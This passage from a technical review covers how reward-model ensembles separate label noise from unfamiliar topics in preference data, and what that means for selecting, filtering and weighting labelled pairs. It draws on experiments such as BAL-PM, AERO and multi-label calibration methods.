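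The objection shows that an uncertain pair can be worthless, but it doesn't justify a low weight for uncertain pairs in general. A developer who expects medical questions should give less weight to pairs on obscure topics, but shouldn't discount a pair just because the models disagree about it. The 2% figure also measures only how often people ask, and a wrong answer about blood thinners can do far more harm than a bad poem.

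### Novel pairs with bad labels

A comparison may be hard for annotators for the same reason it is hard for the models. If few people know about apixaban, the models could disagree strongly on the heart-valve pair and its label could also have a high flip rate, which would be a reason to trust the label less.

The heart-valve label keeps its advantage unless random flips are very common. With 20% of labels flipped, its expected gain falls from 0.431 to 0.137 nats. With 40% flipped, it is about 0.015 nats, still three times the gain from a perfectly reliable label on the South African president.

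These figures are for a developer who knows the flip rate and allows for it. If the one label on the heart-valve question is wrong, a developer who treats it as reliable would cut the combined chance of the two cautious models from 50% to 7.5%. A developer who allows for a flip rate of 20% would cut it only to 24.5%. A mistake on a common topic does less harm because many correct labels outweigh it, but there may be no similar pairs to correct a mistake on an unfamiliar one.

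Systematic errors are a more serious problem. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied labels from AI judges whose preferences differ from people's. If a judge favors long answers, and the more cautious medical answer is always the longer one, its labels cannot show whether it chose an answer for its caution or its length. Without human labels, these pairs provide no information about caution, even though they appear to.

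Selecting or reweighting pairs can make such a bias worse. If a judge overrates long answers on medicine and underrates them on poetry, the errors might cancel across a whole dataset. They would no longer balance if a developer selected mostly medical pairs or gave those pairs more weight.

Du and colleagues' method estimates the judge's bias together with the human preferences, and counts only the information about human preferences that remains after accounting for that bias. It also gives priority to information that would change the language model's behavior. In tests with Chatbot Arena data and 17 AI judges, the method reduced an estimate of the language model's shortfall by 29.1% compared with an otherwise matched method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs. But their theory shows that the method can lose this advantage and do worse if it describes the bias poorly.

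The objection is therefore a good reason not to give extra weight to every pair the models disagree on. It is also a reason to check who labelled the pair and how often such labels are wrong.

### Weights that fade during training

Long training can remove much of a weight's effect, whether helpful or harmful. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect on how often the networks predicted each class, even when the researchers had flipped 5% of the labels.

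When the margin m is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), so a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as adding about 1.6 to the margin. A large network that can fit every label keeps increasing its margins, so this fixed shift matters less and less.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear model can fit every label, weights change the speed of training but not the direction of the final solution. If the labels conflict and no linear model can fit them all, the weights do affect the solution. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the weights' lack of effect more to the shape of the loss than to the size of the network, and shows that losses that decline more slowly at large margins restore the effect.

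But preference training usually ends long before the effect of the weights would fade. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for 3 or 4 passes, but Byrd and Lipton found that its predictions took over 100 passes to stabilize under the most extreme weights. Luo and colleagues trained for one or two passes in their tests of reliability-weighted DPO. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the effect of weights early in training, in networks large enough to fit all their training data.

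Regularization can also preserve the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of it. The prior in the two-feature example works like such a penalty, so a weight of 0.2 permanently reduced the medical coefficient.

Removing examples has a different effect from giving them a small weight. When Byrd and Lipton dropped part of one class, the networks' predictions changed even after long training, and reweighting the remaining examples did not correct the imbalance. A developer who filters out the pairs that divide the models therefore cannot count on longer training to make up for the missing pairs.

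## Experiments that select or discard pairs by uncertainty

If labels are most informative for pairs on which reward models disagree, a developer who labels those pairs should need fewer labels than one who labels random pairs. An early test on language models found no such reduction, but later experiments found one. Other researchers got better models by discarding difficult pairs.

### An early failure and a partial repair

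In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested selection by uncertainty on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels on 92,858 pairs and used each selection method to choose 4,096 to reveal. For each choice, they drew 16 pairs at random and took the one the method ranked highest. One method ranked pairs by how close the predicted probability was to one half, and another by the variance of an ensemble's probabilities. Over five runs, neither produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

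Gleave and Irving suspected that the first method failed because a prediction near one half indicates total uncertainty, which includes label noise, and this noise varied so much between pairs that it masked the epistemic part. The failure of the variance method was more surprising, because in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had used a similar method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it had reduced the number of labels needed in about three-quarters of the tasks.

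To check the variance, they trained one reward model on all the labels and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained new ensembles on them, and compared each ensemble's variance with its actual error. The variance only weakly indicated where an ensemble was wrong, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42. They suspected that the members were too alike because all started from the same pretrained language model.

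Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit pairs with a different ensemble, a set of small networks on top of a frozen seven-billion-parameter language model. They revealed labels in batches of 320, up to 24,000 in all. Choosing pairs by expected information gain again did no better on Reddit test pairs than choosing at random, and the result was the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

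Repeated prompts may be one reason. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch. Expected information gain scores each pair as if it were the only one the developer would label, so ten pairs about the same post can all score highly, even though the last few labels add little after the first few.

Their method, BAL-PM, therefore adds a second term to the score, which favors prompts unlike those already chosen. With this term, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice to fit the Reddit test labels equally well, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles from the CNN/DM dataset, which the models never trained on. Expected information gain alone also beat random choice on the news articles, despite the repeated prompts.

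With 24,000 labelled pairs, BAL-PM matched a model trained on all 92,858. The 24,000 excludes another 33,083 labelled pairs that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. Every method used these extra pairs, so the comparison between methods is fair, but a developer starting without any labels would need more than 24,000.

Repeated prompts probably explain less of the original failure, because Gleave and Irving picked each pair from its own random draw of 16, which limits how often one post can recur. Poor variance estimates are the more likely cause. A reward model of the size they used also agreed with only 62% of the human test labels after training on the whole dataset, which left little room for better pair selection to show a benefit.

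In an appendix, Melo and colleagues found that removing either term from their score made the results worse, so variety among the prompts was not enough alone. The score also did much worse when they kept the variety term but replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty, which they attribute to the noise in preference labels. This is the cleanest evidence that the distinction between epistemic and total uncertainty matters in practice, since only the formula changed, not the ensemble or the data.

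### Two kinds of uncertainty, two opposite rules

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, built a method that seeks out one kind of uncertainty and avoids the other. In each round, the language model in training writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts. Twenty small reward networks, which share one encoder, each vote for their favorite response. If v_j is the share of votes for response j, the vote entropy is

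VE = −Σ_j v_j ln v_j

Vote entropy is 0 when the ensemble's vote is unanimous. AERO uses an automatic threshold to divide the prompts into a high-entropy group, which it sends out for labelling, and a low-entropy group, which the ensemble labels. The language model trains on both sets of labels, but the ensemble trains only on the external ones.

AERO's other rule excludes any pair for which the average entropy of the networks' predictions is above 0.6 nats. This average is the aleatoric term in the entropy split. A single network's entropy is above 0.6 nats when its predicted probability is between 0.29 and 0.71.

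Suppose the four-member ensemble from earlier applied these rules to prompts that had only two responses each:

| Prompt | Votes | Average entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem about refried beans | Arbitrary | 0.693 | Dropped |
| Heart valve | 2–2 | 0.262 | Sent for labelling |
| South African president | 4–0 | 0.262 | Ensemble picks GPT-4's answer |

The hurried annotator would never get the chance to click on "Jacob Zuma".

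AERO needs the second rule because votes don't record how strong a preference is. If the four models gave the first poem probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51, the vote would split as evenly as it does on the heart valve, but the expected information gain from a label would be only 0.0002 nats. In AERO's runs, the prompts sent for labelling had about six times the vote entropy of the others, but the pairs chosen from them had only about twice the expected information gain.

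The table below gives the final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of outside labels in brackets. Online DPO requests a label for every prompt. SEA, an earlier method, also uses an ensemble to choose pairs but does not choose prompts by disagreement.

| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
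| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did at least as well as SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels. The 8B result comes from a single run, and on another test, Arena-Hard, the final 8B model scored only 17.2%, against 17.0% before training.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with a control that sent the same share of prompts for labelling but chose them at random, because a method that requests fewer labels might look efficient whichever prompts it picks. Over three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of labels, so the choice of prompts mattered.

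The random-assignment control doesn't show why selecting by uncertainty helped. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the ensemble's own labels, only 76.4% matched the outside labeller's, even though the ensemble's uncertainty on those pairs had appeared low. With random assignment, the ensemble also had to label the prompts on which its members disagreed most, presumably with more mistakes. AERO may have done better because outside labels on those prompts were more informative, or because it avoided training on the ensemble's least reliable labels. Only the first explanation applies to a dataset in which people have already labelled every pair.

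AERO's automatic threshold also sent out more prompts for labeling than seemed necessary. In a single run, sending out only the 15% of prompts with the highest vote entropy gave a final win rate of 66.2% over the starting model, using 10,400 labels. AERO's threshold gave about 64% with 27,000. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged these comparisons, so the result needs an independent check.

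Turning off the ambiguity filter made little difference. The versions with and without it performed almost equally for the first half of training, and then the filtered version kept a small lead while training on about 5.5% fewer pairs.

AERO's labels contained no annotator noise, so this result doesn't show that ambiguous pairs are harmless. The labels came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the difference. Even two equally good poems would get the same label every time. By the unlimited-data test, a high average entropy here reflects what the networks haven't learned, or can't learn, rather than randomness in the labels.

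The filter's behavior fits this reading. It removed the most pairs just after it began, when the networks had trained on only 1,024 labels, and settled at 5 to 10 per round as they learned more. The language model's responses also changed over the same period, which may have contributed. AERO is therefore a much better test of seeking disagreement than of avoiding ambiguity. Singhal and colleagues suggest trying noisy or real human feedback next.

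### Selection with random labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) included the randomness that AERO's simulated labels lacked. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they scored two responses with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew the label at random with that probability. Two responses with nearly equal scores therefore get a nearly random label, as they would from a person.

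One experiment trained a version of Gemma with nine billion parameters. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks selected the pair whose preference probability varied most across the networks. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this approach matched an ordinary method that used 200,000 labels on responses from the original model.

Uncertainty accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. The method that achieved it also updated both models continually as labels came in, and it added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the performance collapse common in this kind of training. Choosing responses by variance also beat a version that had both features but asked about two of the 16 responses at random, which is a better comparison for judging the effect of uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues attribute a large gain to each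 of continual updating and uncertainty-guided choice. They forecast a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolation.

One of their examples shows how variance separates ignorance from ambiguity without a filter. A prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The first pair is a near-tie, for which every network should predict about one half, so the low variance gave no reason to select it. Selecting pairs with predictions near one half would have favored this one.

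### Better results after removing hard pairs

On datasets that people or AI judges have already labelled, some researchers report the opposite, that models improve when the developer leaves out the most difficult pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured each model's loss on the half it had not trained on. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. They call the pairs with the highest average loss difficult.

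Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. In further runs with four language models and two datasets, models trained on the easier pairs consistently beat models trained on all pairs. Sorting the easier pairs by difficulty made little difference compared with random order, so the benefit came from removing the harder pairs.

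This measure of difficulty depends on the label, and it does not single out either kind of uncertainty. Applied to the four-member ensemble, it gives:

| Pair | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 2.65 |
| Unfamiliar, correct label | 1.36 |
| Tied, either label | 0.69 |
| South African president, correct label | 0.08 |

A developer who removed the two most difficult pairs would discard the one mislabeled by a wrong click and the one containing the cardiologists' advice, but keep the pair of poems. AERO would discard the poems and select the heart-valve pair for labeling.

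Gao and colleagues argue that most difficult pairs are not labelling errors. They reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of a small, clean dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. But reversing the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong, and reversing the labels on near-ties would achieve nothing. The test shows that most of the difficult pairs were not mislabelled, but many could still have been mislabelled or near-ties.

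They also used another reward model, ArmoRM, to correct the labels in UltraFeedback. This raised the two win rates by only 0.3 and 0.9 points, far less than removing half the data did. However, difficult pairs harmed performance more in UltraFeedback, which is known for labelling errors, than in the cleaner dataset, so noise probably explains some of the effect.

Their own explanation is that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. Training worked best on 64% of the data for a model with three billion parameters and on 81% for one with 14 billion. Label noise alone would not produce this pattern, because a random label doesn't become informative when a larger model trains on it. Some of the pairs that hurt the small model must have contained information the large one could use.

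It is still hard to tell whether the model is too small to learn the difficult pairs or just unfamiliar with their topics. A larger model can represent finer distinctions, but it has usually also retained more facts from its earlier training, perhaps including some about blood thinners. One could separate the two explanations by adding more pairs on the same topics and checking whether the loss falls with the model size unchanged. Gao and colleagues instead mixed random pairs into the difficult ones, in case a sudden change of material was making the model forget, and found no improvement.

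A pair is therefore "hard" in this work when models trained on similar data tend to contradict its label. The evidence suggests that the models' limits are a large part of the cause, along with some label noise. A developer training a small model may reasonably leave such pairs out, but deleting them from the dataset would remove examples that are useful for training a larger model later.

### Making comparisons ambiguous

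Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated ambiguous preferences in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They generated 16,384 training comparisons between two actions with known rewards. In 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. The more comparisons they altered, the more reward the trained network lost by choosing the worse action.

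The paper takes this result as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. However, it compares clear labels with ambiguous labels on the same number of pairs, and never compares ambiguous labels with no labels. Near-random labels will always be worse than clear ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether a developer who already has ambiguous labels should discard them.

The altered comparisons also differ from true near-ties. The rewards were unchanged, so one action was often clearly better even though the labels were nearly random, as if laypeople had voted on the heart-valve question. If the better action should win 95% of the time but 80% of the labels become random, it wins only 59% of the time, and the margin a network would learn falls from 2.9 to 0.4. Removing the random labels would correct this bias. When two poems are equally good, an even split of labels is correct, so there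 is no such bias to remove.

Removing near-ties can still save effort. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much preference probabilities vary from one pair of responses to another. A prompt ranks low if the two responses in most of its pairs look about equally good. DPO on the highest-ranked prompts beat DPO on randomly chosen or low-ranked ones across several models and datasets. This result doesn't conflict with selecting pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, because the variance is across responses and not across reward models. A developer could do both, as AERO does.

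### From choosing labels to weighting them

A developer choosing which pairs to label has a limited budget, so labelling one pair means not labelling another. Once the labels exist, using them all takes only computing time. Labelling a pair that merely repeats what the model knows is therefore a poor use of the budget, but if the pair has already been labelled, its label is still correct and there is little reason to give it a low weight.

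Nor does a valuable label automatically deserve extra weight. In the earlier example with two features, 20 pairs of medical answers had to determine one coefficient. The average squared error of that coefficient depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight on the 20 medical pairs | Error from the pull towards zero | Error from random labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
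| 5 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

A weight of 5 treats 20 labels as if they were 100, so the model fits their random variation too closely. This does much less harm than a weight of 0.2, but a weight of 1 is best in this example, even though these labels are the most informative ones a developer could buy. The selection experiments are therefore stronger evidence against down-weighting pairs on which the models disagree than for up-weighting them.

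The timing of the measurement also differs. BAL-PM, AERO and Asghari and colleagues measured disagreement before the ensemble had trained on the label. A weighting scheme may measure it afterwards, as Uncertainty-Penalized DPO mostly does. Disagreement that remains after training may be more closely related to conflicting labels than disagreement before training is, so results about one may not hold for the other.

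A few recent experiments do test weights on pairs that already have labels. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reduces updates on pairs that it rates as uncertain. Its test flips a share of the labels at random and reports win rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Labels flipped | DPO | TUR-DPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 62.8% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 4.7 |
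| 20% | 47.6% | 55.9% | 8.3 |
| 30% | 42.1% | 51.3% | 9.2 |

The method's growing lead over plain DPO suggests that it limits the harm from wrong labels. But it was already 4.1 points ahead with no flipped labels, about half its lead with 20% flipped. The method also takes the structure of the model's reasoning into account, as the paper's full title indicates, so a comparison with plain DPO can't isolate the effect of the uncertainty weights.

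Qu and colleagues, whose weights depend on the model's current margin, also flipped some labels at random. In tests on Reddit summaries, their method beat ordinary DPO and four variants, including several designed for noisy labels. Flipped pairs received lower weights on average than unflipped ones, but the gap narrowed as the share of flips grew.

Both experiments introduce random errors throughout the data, which is where such weights should work best. Neither measures what happens to correct labels on rare topics, and the earlier tests of Uncertainty-Penalized DPO and DORM don't resolve this either.

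A direct test would start with one human-labelled dataset and an ensemble trained without the labels it will weight. The developer would train one model with low weights on the pairs on which the ensemble's members disagree, another with equal weights, and a third with the same low weights assigned to random pairs. The third model is a control, because low weights also weaken training overall, which can help or hurt by itself. Scoring the three models separately on common and rare topics would show whether the model needed the down-weighted labels.

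## Estimating the two separately and setting weights to match

A weighting scheme that treats noisy labels and unfamiliar topics differently needs a usable estimate of each. Ensemble estimates often mix the two, and collecting more than one label for some pairs is the most reliable way to separate them.

### How ignorance can look like something else

The four-member ensemble used so far revealed its ignorance about heart valves because its members made confident guesses that differed. Other ensembles could know just as little and produce very different numbers:

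| Four models on the heart-valve pair | Predictions | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, with different guesses | 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.262 | 0.431 | An unfamiliar pair |
| Confident, with a shared mistake | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.262 | 0.005 | A flipped label |
| Barely trained | 0.45, 0.55, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.690 | 0.003 | A tie |

Reward models that have most of their parameters in common are likely to make the same mistakes. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured the disagreement among ten reward models that they describe as independently trained. According to their appendix, they first trained a single reward model based on Gemma-2B, then added nine more output layers, froze everything else and trained only the ten output layers. Each output layer has 2,048 parameters, and all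 ten take the same internal representation of the text as input.

If z_a and z_b are the representations of the two responses, and θ_k holds the parameters of head k, that head's margin is

m_k = θ_k · (z_a − z_b)

Suppose the frozen part of the model represents "yes, you can switch to apixaban" and "no, you can't" almost identically. Then z_a − z_b is close to zero, every head gives a margin near zero, and the ensemble scores the pair as a tie. Adding more heads would not help, because they all share the frozen part, which lacks the information needed to separate the two answers.

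Even separate models can make the same wrong prediction if none of them can represent the right one. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained an ensemble on a large sample from a simple curve that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. The ensemble failed to fit part of the curve, but its estimated uncertainty there was low because its members had converged on similar wrong predictions.

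Larger models may also disagree less. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained ensembles of image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the models grew, to about 20% for the largest. The larger models were also more accurate, so some of this fall probably reflects real knowledge, but the decomposition formula itself also contributes.

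If four models are each completely certain, they can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so the epistemic term must be 0, 0.56 or 0.69 nats. Any value in between requires at least one model to be unsure, which adds to the aleatoric term. If three models are certain of one response and the fourth gives the other a 10% chance, the aleatoric term is 0.081 and the epistemic term is 0.036. Christensen and colleagues proved that, for a yes/no label, no other set of four predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic term.

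This restriction applies only when the average entropy is below 0.693/N nats for an ensemble of N models. With four models, the threshold is about 0.17 nats, which is the average entropy when each model is about 96% sure. Larger ensembles have a smaller restricted region, and in the experiments they also had a higher epistemic share.

Barely trained models have the opposite problem. In *RewardUQ*, the predictions of the smaller reward models clustered around 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues trained a second ensemble, with twenty heads on a one-billion-parameter model, using about 9,200 human-labelled pairs. On held-out pairs, the average head was right 58.6% of the time and had a loss of 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by always predicting 0.5. If most of its predictions were close to 0.5, the entropy formula would count nearly all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Some of that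 uncertainty surely comes from noise in the human labels, but the formula would give the same result if the labels were perfect and the models had learned almost nothing.

### Differences in score that cancel within a pair

Constant offsets between models, which cancel within a pair, can make the spread of raw scores much larger than the spread of margins. Banerjee and colleagues measured both kinds of spread for their ten heads, on four sets of pairs from RewardBench. The scores run from 1 to 20, and the table gives the average variance across the heads:

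| Set of pairs | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads' errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally large, the variance of the margin would be twice that of a single score, or between 8 and 11. The measured values imply that 72% of the variance on Chat and 99% on Reasoning was common to both responses and cancelled when the scores were subtracted.

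A weight based on single scores would treat the Reasoning pairs as slightly more uncertain than the Chat pairs, although the heads' margins varied 26 times as much on Chat. The simplest fix is to compute each model's margin first and then measure the spread of the margins. *RewardUQ* needs ranges for the individual scores, so it instead adds a training penalty proportional to the square of r(x, a) + r(x, b), which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. It calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

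Removing the constants doesn't make the remaining spread a good measure of reward-model uncertainty. The ten heads may agree on Reasoning because they have learned to score it correctly or because they use the same representation. The spread among a few models is also a poor estimate of the spread among many. If the models' errors are normally distributed, a variance estimated from three models has a standard error as large as the variance itself. With five models the standard error is 71% of the variance, and with twenty it is 32%.

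A simulation by Banerjee and colleagues shows that such errors can matter. Their method makes smaller changes to the probabilities of responses whose rewards are uncertain. They counted how often the result was no better than the starting point:

| Source of the variances | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty ignored | 3.4% |
| Estimated from 3 models | 5.2% |
| Estimated from 5 models | 2.3% |
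| Estimated from 20 models | 1.0% |
| Known exactly | 0.8% |

With three models, ignoring uncertainty would have been better. The simulation is about choosing responses rather than weighting labelled pairs, but a weight computed from three models' variance would contain the same estimation error.

### Choosing a method

Changing the uncertainty method may help less than starting from a better model. *RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble with separate small additions to every layer, Monte Carlo dropout in a model trained with DPO, and a single output layer with a probability distribution over its parameters. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench.

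Each method gives a range for each response's reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The benchmark's main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. No method was best in every setting. The language model's size and earlier training made the most difference.

The two methods that keep the language model frozen improved considerably when the model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. This fits the explanation that output layers can't make up for information missing from their shared representation. But that starting model had also been trained on far more preference data, so the improvement may come more from better predictions than from better uncertainty estimates.

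RewardBench treats one response in every pair as correct, so it doesn't test whether a method can distinguish ties from ignorance. Good calibration doesn't show this either. The methods' upper and lower bounds had calibration errors below 0.01, but this measure penalizes a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so very wide ranges would also score well. Johnson and colleagues also point out that a model that predicts 50% for every coin is perfectly calibrated on a mixture of coins biased towards heads and coins equally biased towards tails.

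### Estimates that rise and fall together

Researchers have tested the separation more directly on images that were each labelled by several people. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to the predictions of twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. At a correlation of 1, both estimates would put the images in the same order, and a developer would learn nothing from having both.

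*Not Just How Much, But Where* points out that even well-calibrated models should give correlated estimates when the two kinds of uncertainty occur together in the data. ImageNet, for example, contains relatively few ambiguous pictures, so a model also has less data about them. The two kinds probably occur together in preference data too, because questions that few annotators can judge are likely to be rare in the training set.

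But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the data account for a correlation of at most 0.45, so this can't be the whole explanation. The way a model is trained may also matter. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a correlation of 0.985 between the two kinds of uncertainty in a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 in a model trained from scratch. Reward models nearly always start from a pretrained language model.

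Preference data normally contains a lot of label noise, which can make the epistemic estimate useless. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators did little better than chance once the data contained substantial aleatoric uncertainty.

Estimating each quantity from a different source seems to work better than splitting one total. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's predictive uncertainty with a measure of how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, and the distance was unrelated to how much people disagreed about the image. The distance measure also had a lead in detecting unfamiliar images, but the comparison was unfair because its training included the same kind of corrupted images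 as the test. The lead disappeared when the researchers corrupted the images more heavily.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) goes further and gives each estimate its own parameters and training target. The epistemic part learns to predict reducible errors, and the aleatoric part persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially lowered the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. But the aleatoric part needs examples of ambiguity to learn from, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't directly record which pairs are ambiguous.

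### What a second label adds

With one label per pair, only a model's prediction can distinguish a tie from a flip, but more labels per pair provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model.

If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first response, two independent labels agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators independently prefer the first response in a pair with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% for a tie, 82% when p is 0.9 and 94% when p is 0.97. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the aleatoric variance. A developer who collects two labels for each of many pairs can therefore estimate the average aleatoric variance by halving the disagreement rate, without a reward model.

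Two labels give much less information about an individual pair, since they agree on half of all ties. Suppose a developer wants to tell a tie from a pair with a preference probability of 0.8, and will accept a 5% chance of error either way. The usual normal approximation gives about 24 labels. With 25 labels, if 17 or more votes for the first response count as a clear preference, the exact error rates are 5.4% for ties and 4.7% for the other pairs. If the developer doesn't know in advance which response might be better, the number of labels needed rises to about 30. Classifying 20,000 pairs would then take around 600,000 labels.

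Checking a suspected flip usually takes far fewer labels than identifying a near-tie. Suppose that 97% of careful judges agree about the South African president, that 10% of labels are flipped at random, and that the developer doesn't know whether the model or the recorded label is wrong. A second annotator would confirm the recorded label 88% of the time if it is right and 12% of the time if it is wrong, so one extra label changes the odds that the recorded label is right by a factor of seven.

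### Pooling a few labels over many pairs

A developer can avoid paying for dozens of labels per pair by combining evidence from pairs with similar model predictions. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for ten pairs, and the developer collects two labels for each. If all ten are ties, the two labels should agree on about five of them. If each pair has a clear winner that 97% of people would choose, but the model can't predict which response it is, the labels should agree on nine or ten. A rule that attributes the 0.5 predictions to model uncertainty when the labels agree on eight or more pairs would be wrong 5.5% of the time in the first case and 1.7% in the second. These twenty labels provide more information about the group than twenty labels on one pair would.

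Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. The model learns to predict two independent answers to the same question, and it can see the first answer when it predicts the second. They call this "cheating", by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbor's paper. Seeing the first answer helps only if the model didn't already know how the answers are distributed. They measure the model's ignorance about answer y as

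V(y) = p(y₁ = y) × [ p(y₂ = y | y₁ = y) − p(y₁ = y) ]

where y₁ and y₂ are the two answers.

For the poems, the model should predict 0.5 for the second label whatever the first one was, so V is 0. Suppose the model treats the heart-valve pair as one of many medical pairs. In half of them, 97% of people prefer the first response, and in the other half, 97% prefer the second. The model's prediction for the first label is 0.5. Given that label, its predicted probability that the second will match should rise to 0.942. V is then 0.5 × 0.442, or 0.221, and the remaining 0.029 of the total variance of 0.25 is the annotators' own inconsistency. An ordinary ensemble could easily have reported a tie for the same pairs.

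The result holds if the model's predictions for the two answers together are well calibrated. Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, it does not require a model capable of fitting the truth. If the model cannot tell two kinds of medical question apart, for example, V includes the resulting error. For yes/no answers, the researchers also show how to calculate valid confidence intervals for the true probability from a badly calibrated model, if they have a separate set of questions with two answers each. Preference labels are yes/no answers, but the researchers ran their tests on ambiguous images, artificial language and a navigation task.

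*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach to k labels per item. The extended method guarantees that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over all items for which the model makes the same prediction. Two labels are enough for the variance version of the split, which depends only on the averages of p and p². Entropy depends on p in a more complicated way, so more labels give a closer estimate. Even so, the paper finds that small values of k are already useful.

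A developer can apply the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The amount of data needed can grow as 2^k for a yes/no label, so a very large k is impractical. The paper leaves open how to divide a budget between more labels per item and more items.

Both methods describe groups of pairs, not individual pairs. If two labels agree on 72% of the pairs in a group, half the pairs in the group may be ties and the other half may have a clear winner, or every pair may have a preference probability of about 0.83. The developer needs more labels, or a model that can distinguish the pairs, to decide how to treat each one.

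The two labels must also come from different annotators, chosen at random. Suppose again that half of the annotators choose the first poem 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Labels from two random people agree half the time, as they should for an evenly split pair. Two labels from the same person agree 82% of the time, which would raise V from 0 to 0.16. A stable difference in taste would then be counted as something the model could learn from the poems.

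### A test on subjective text

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, evaluated both estimates on GoEmotions, a dataset in which three to five annotators labelled each Reddit comment with emotions and often disagreed. The researchers trained an output layer on top of a frozen language model, using the share of annotators who chose each emotion as the target. They sampled 30 versions of this layer and used them like an ensemble.

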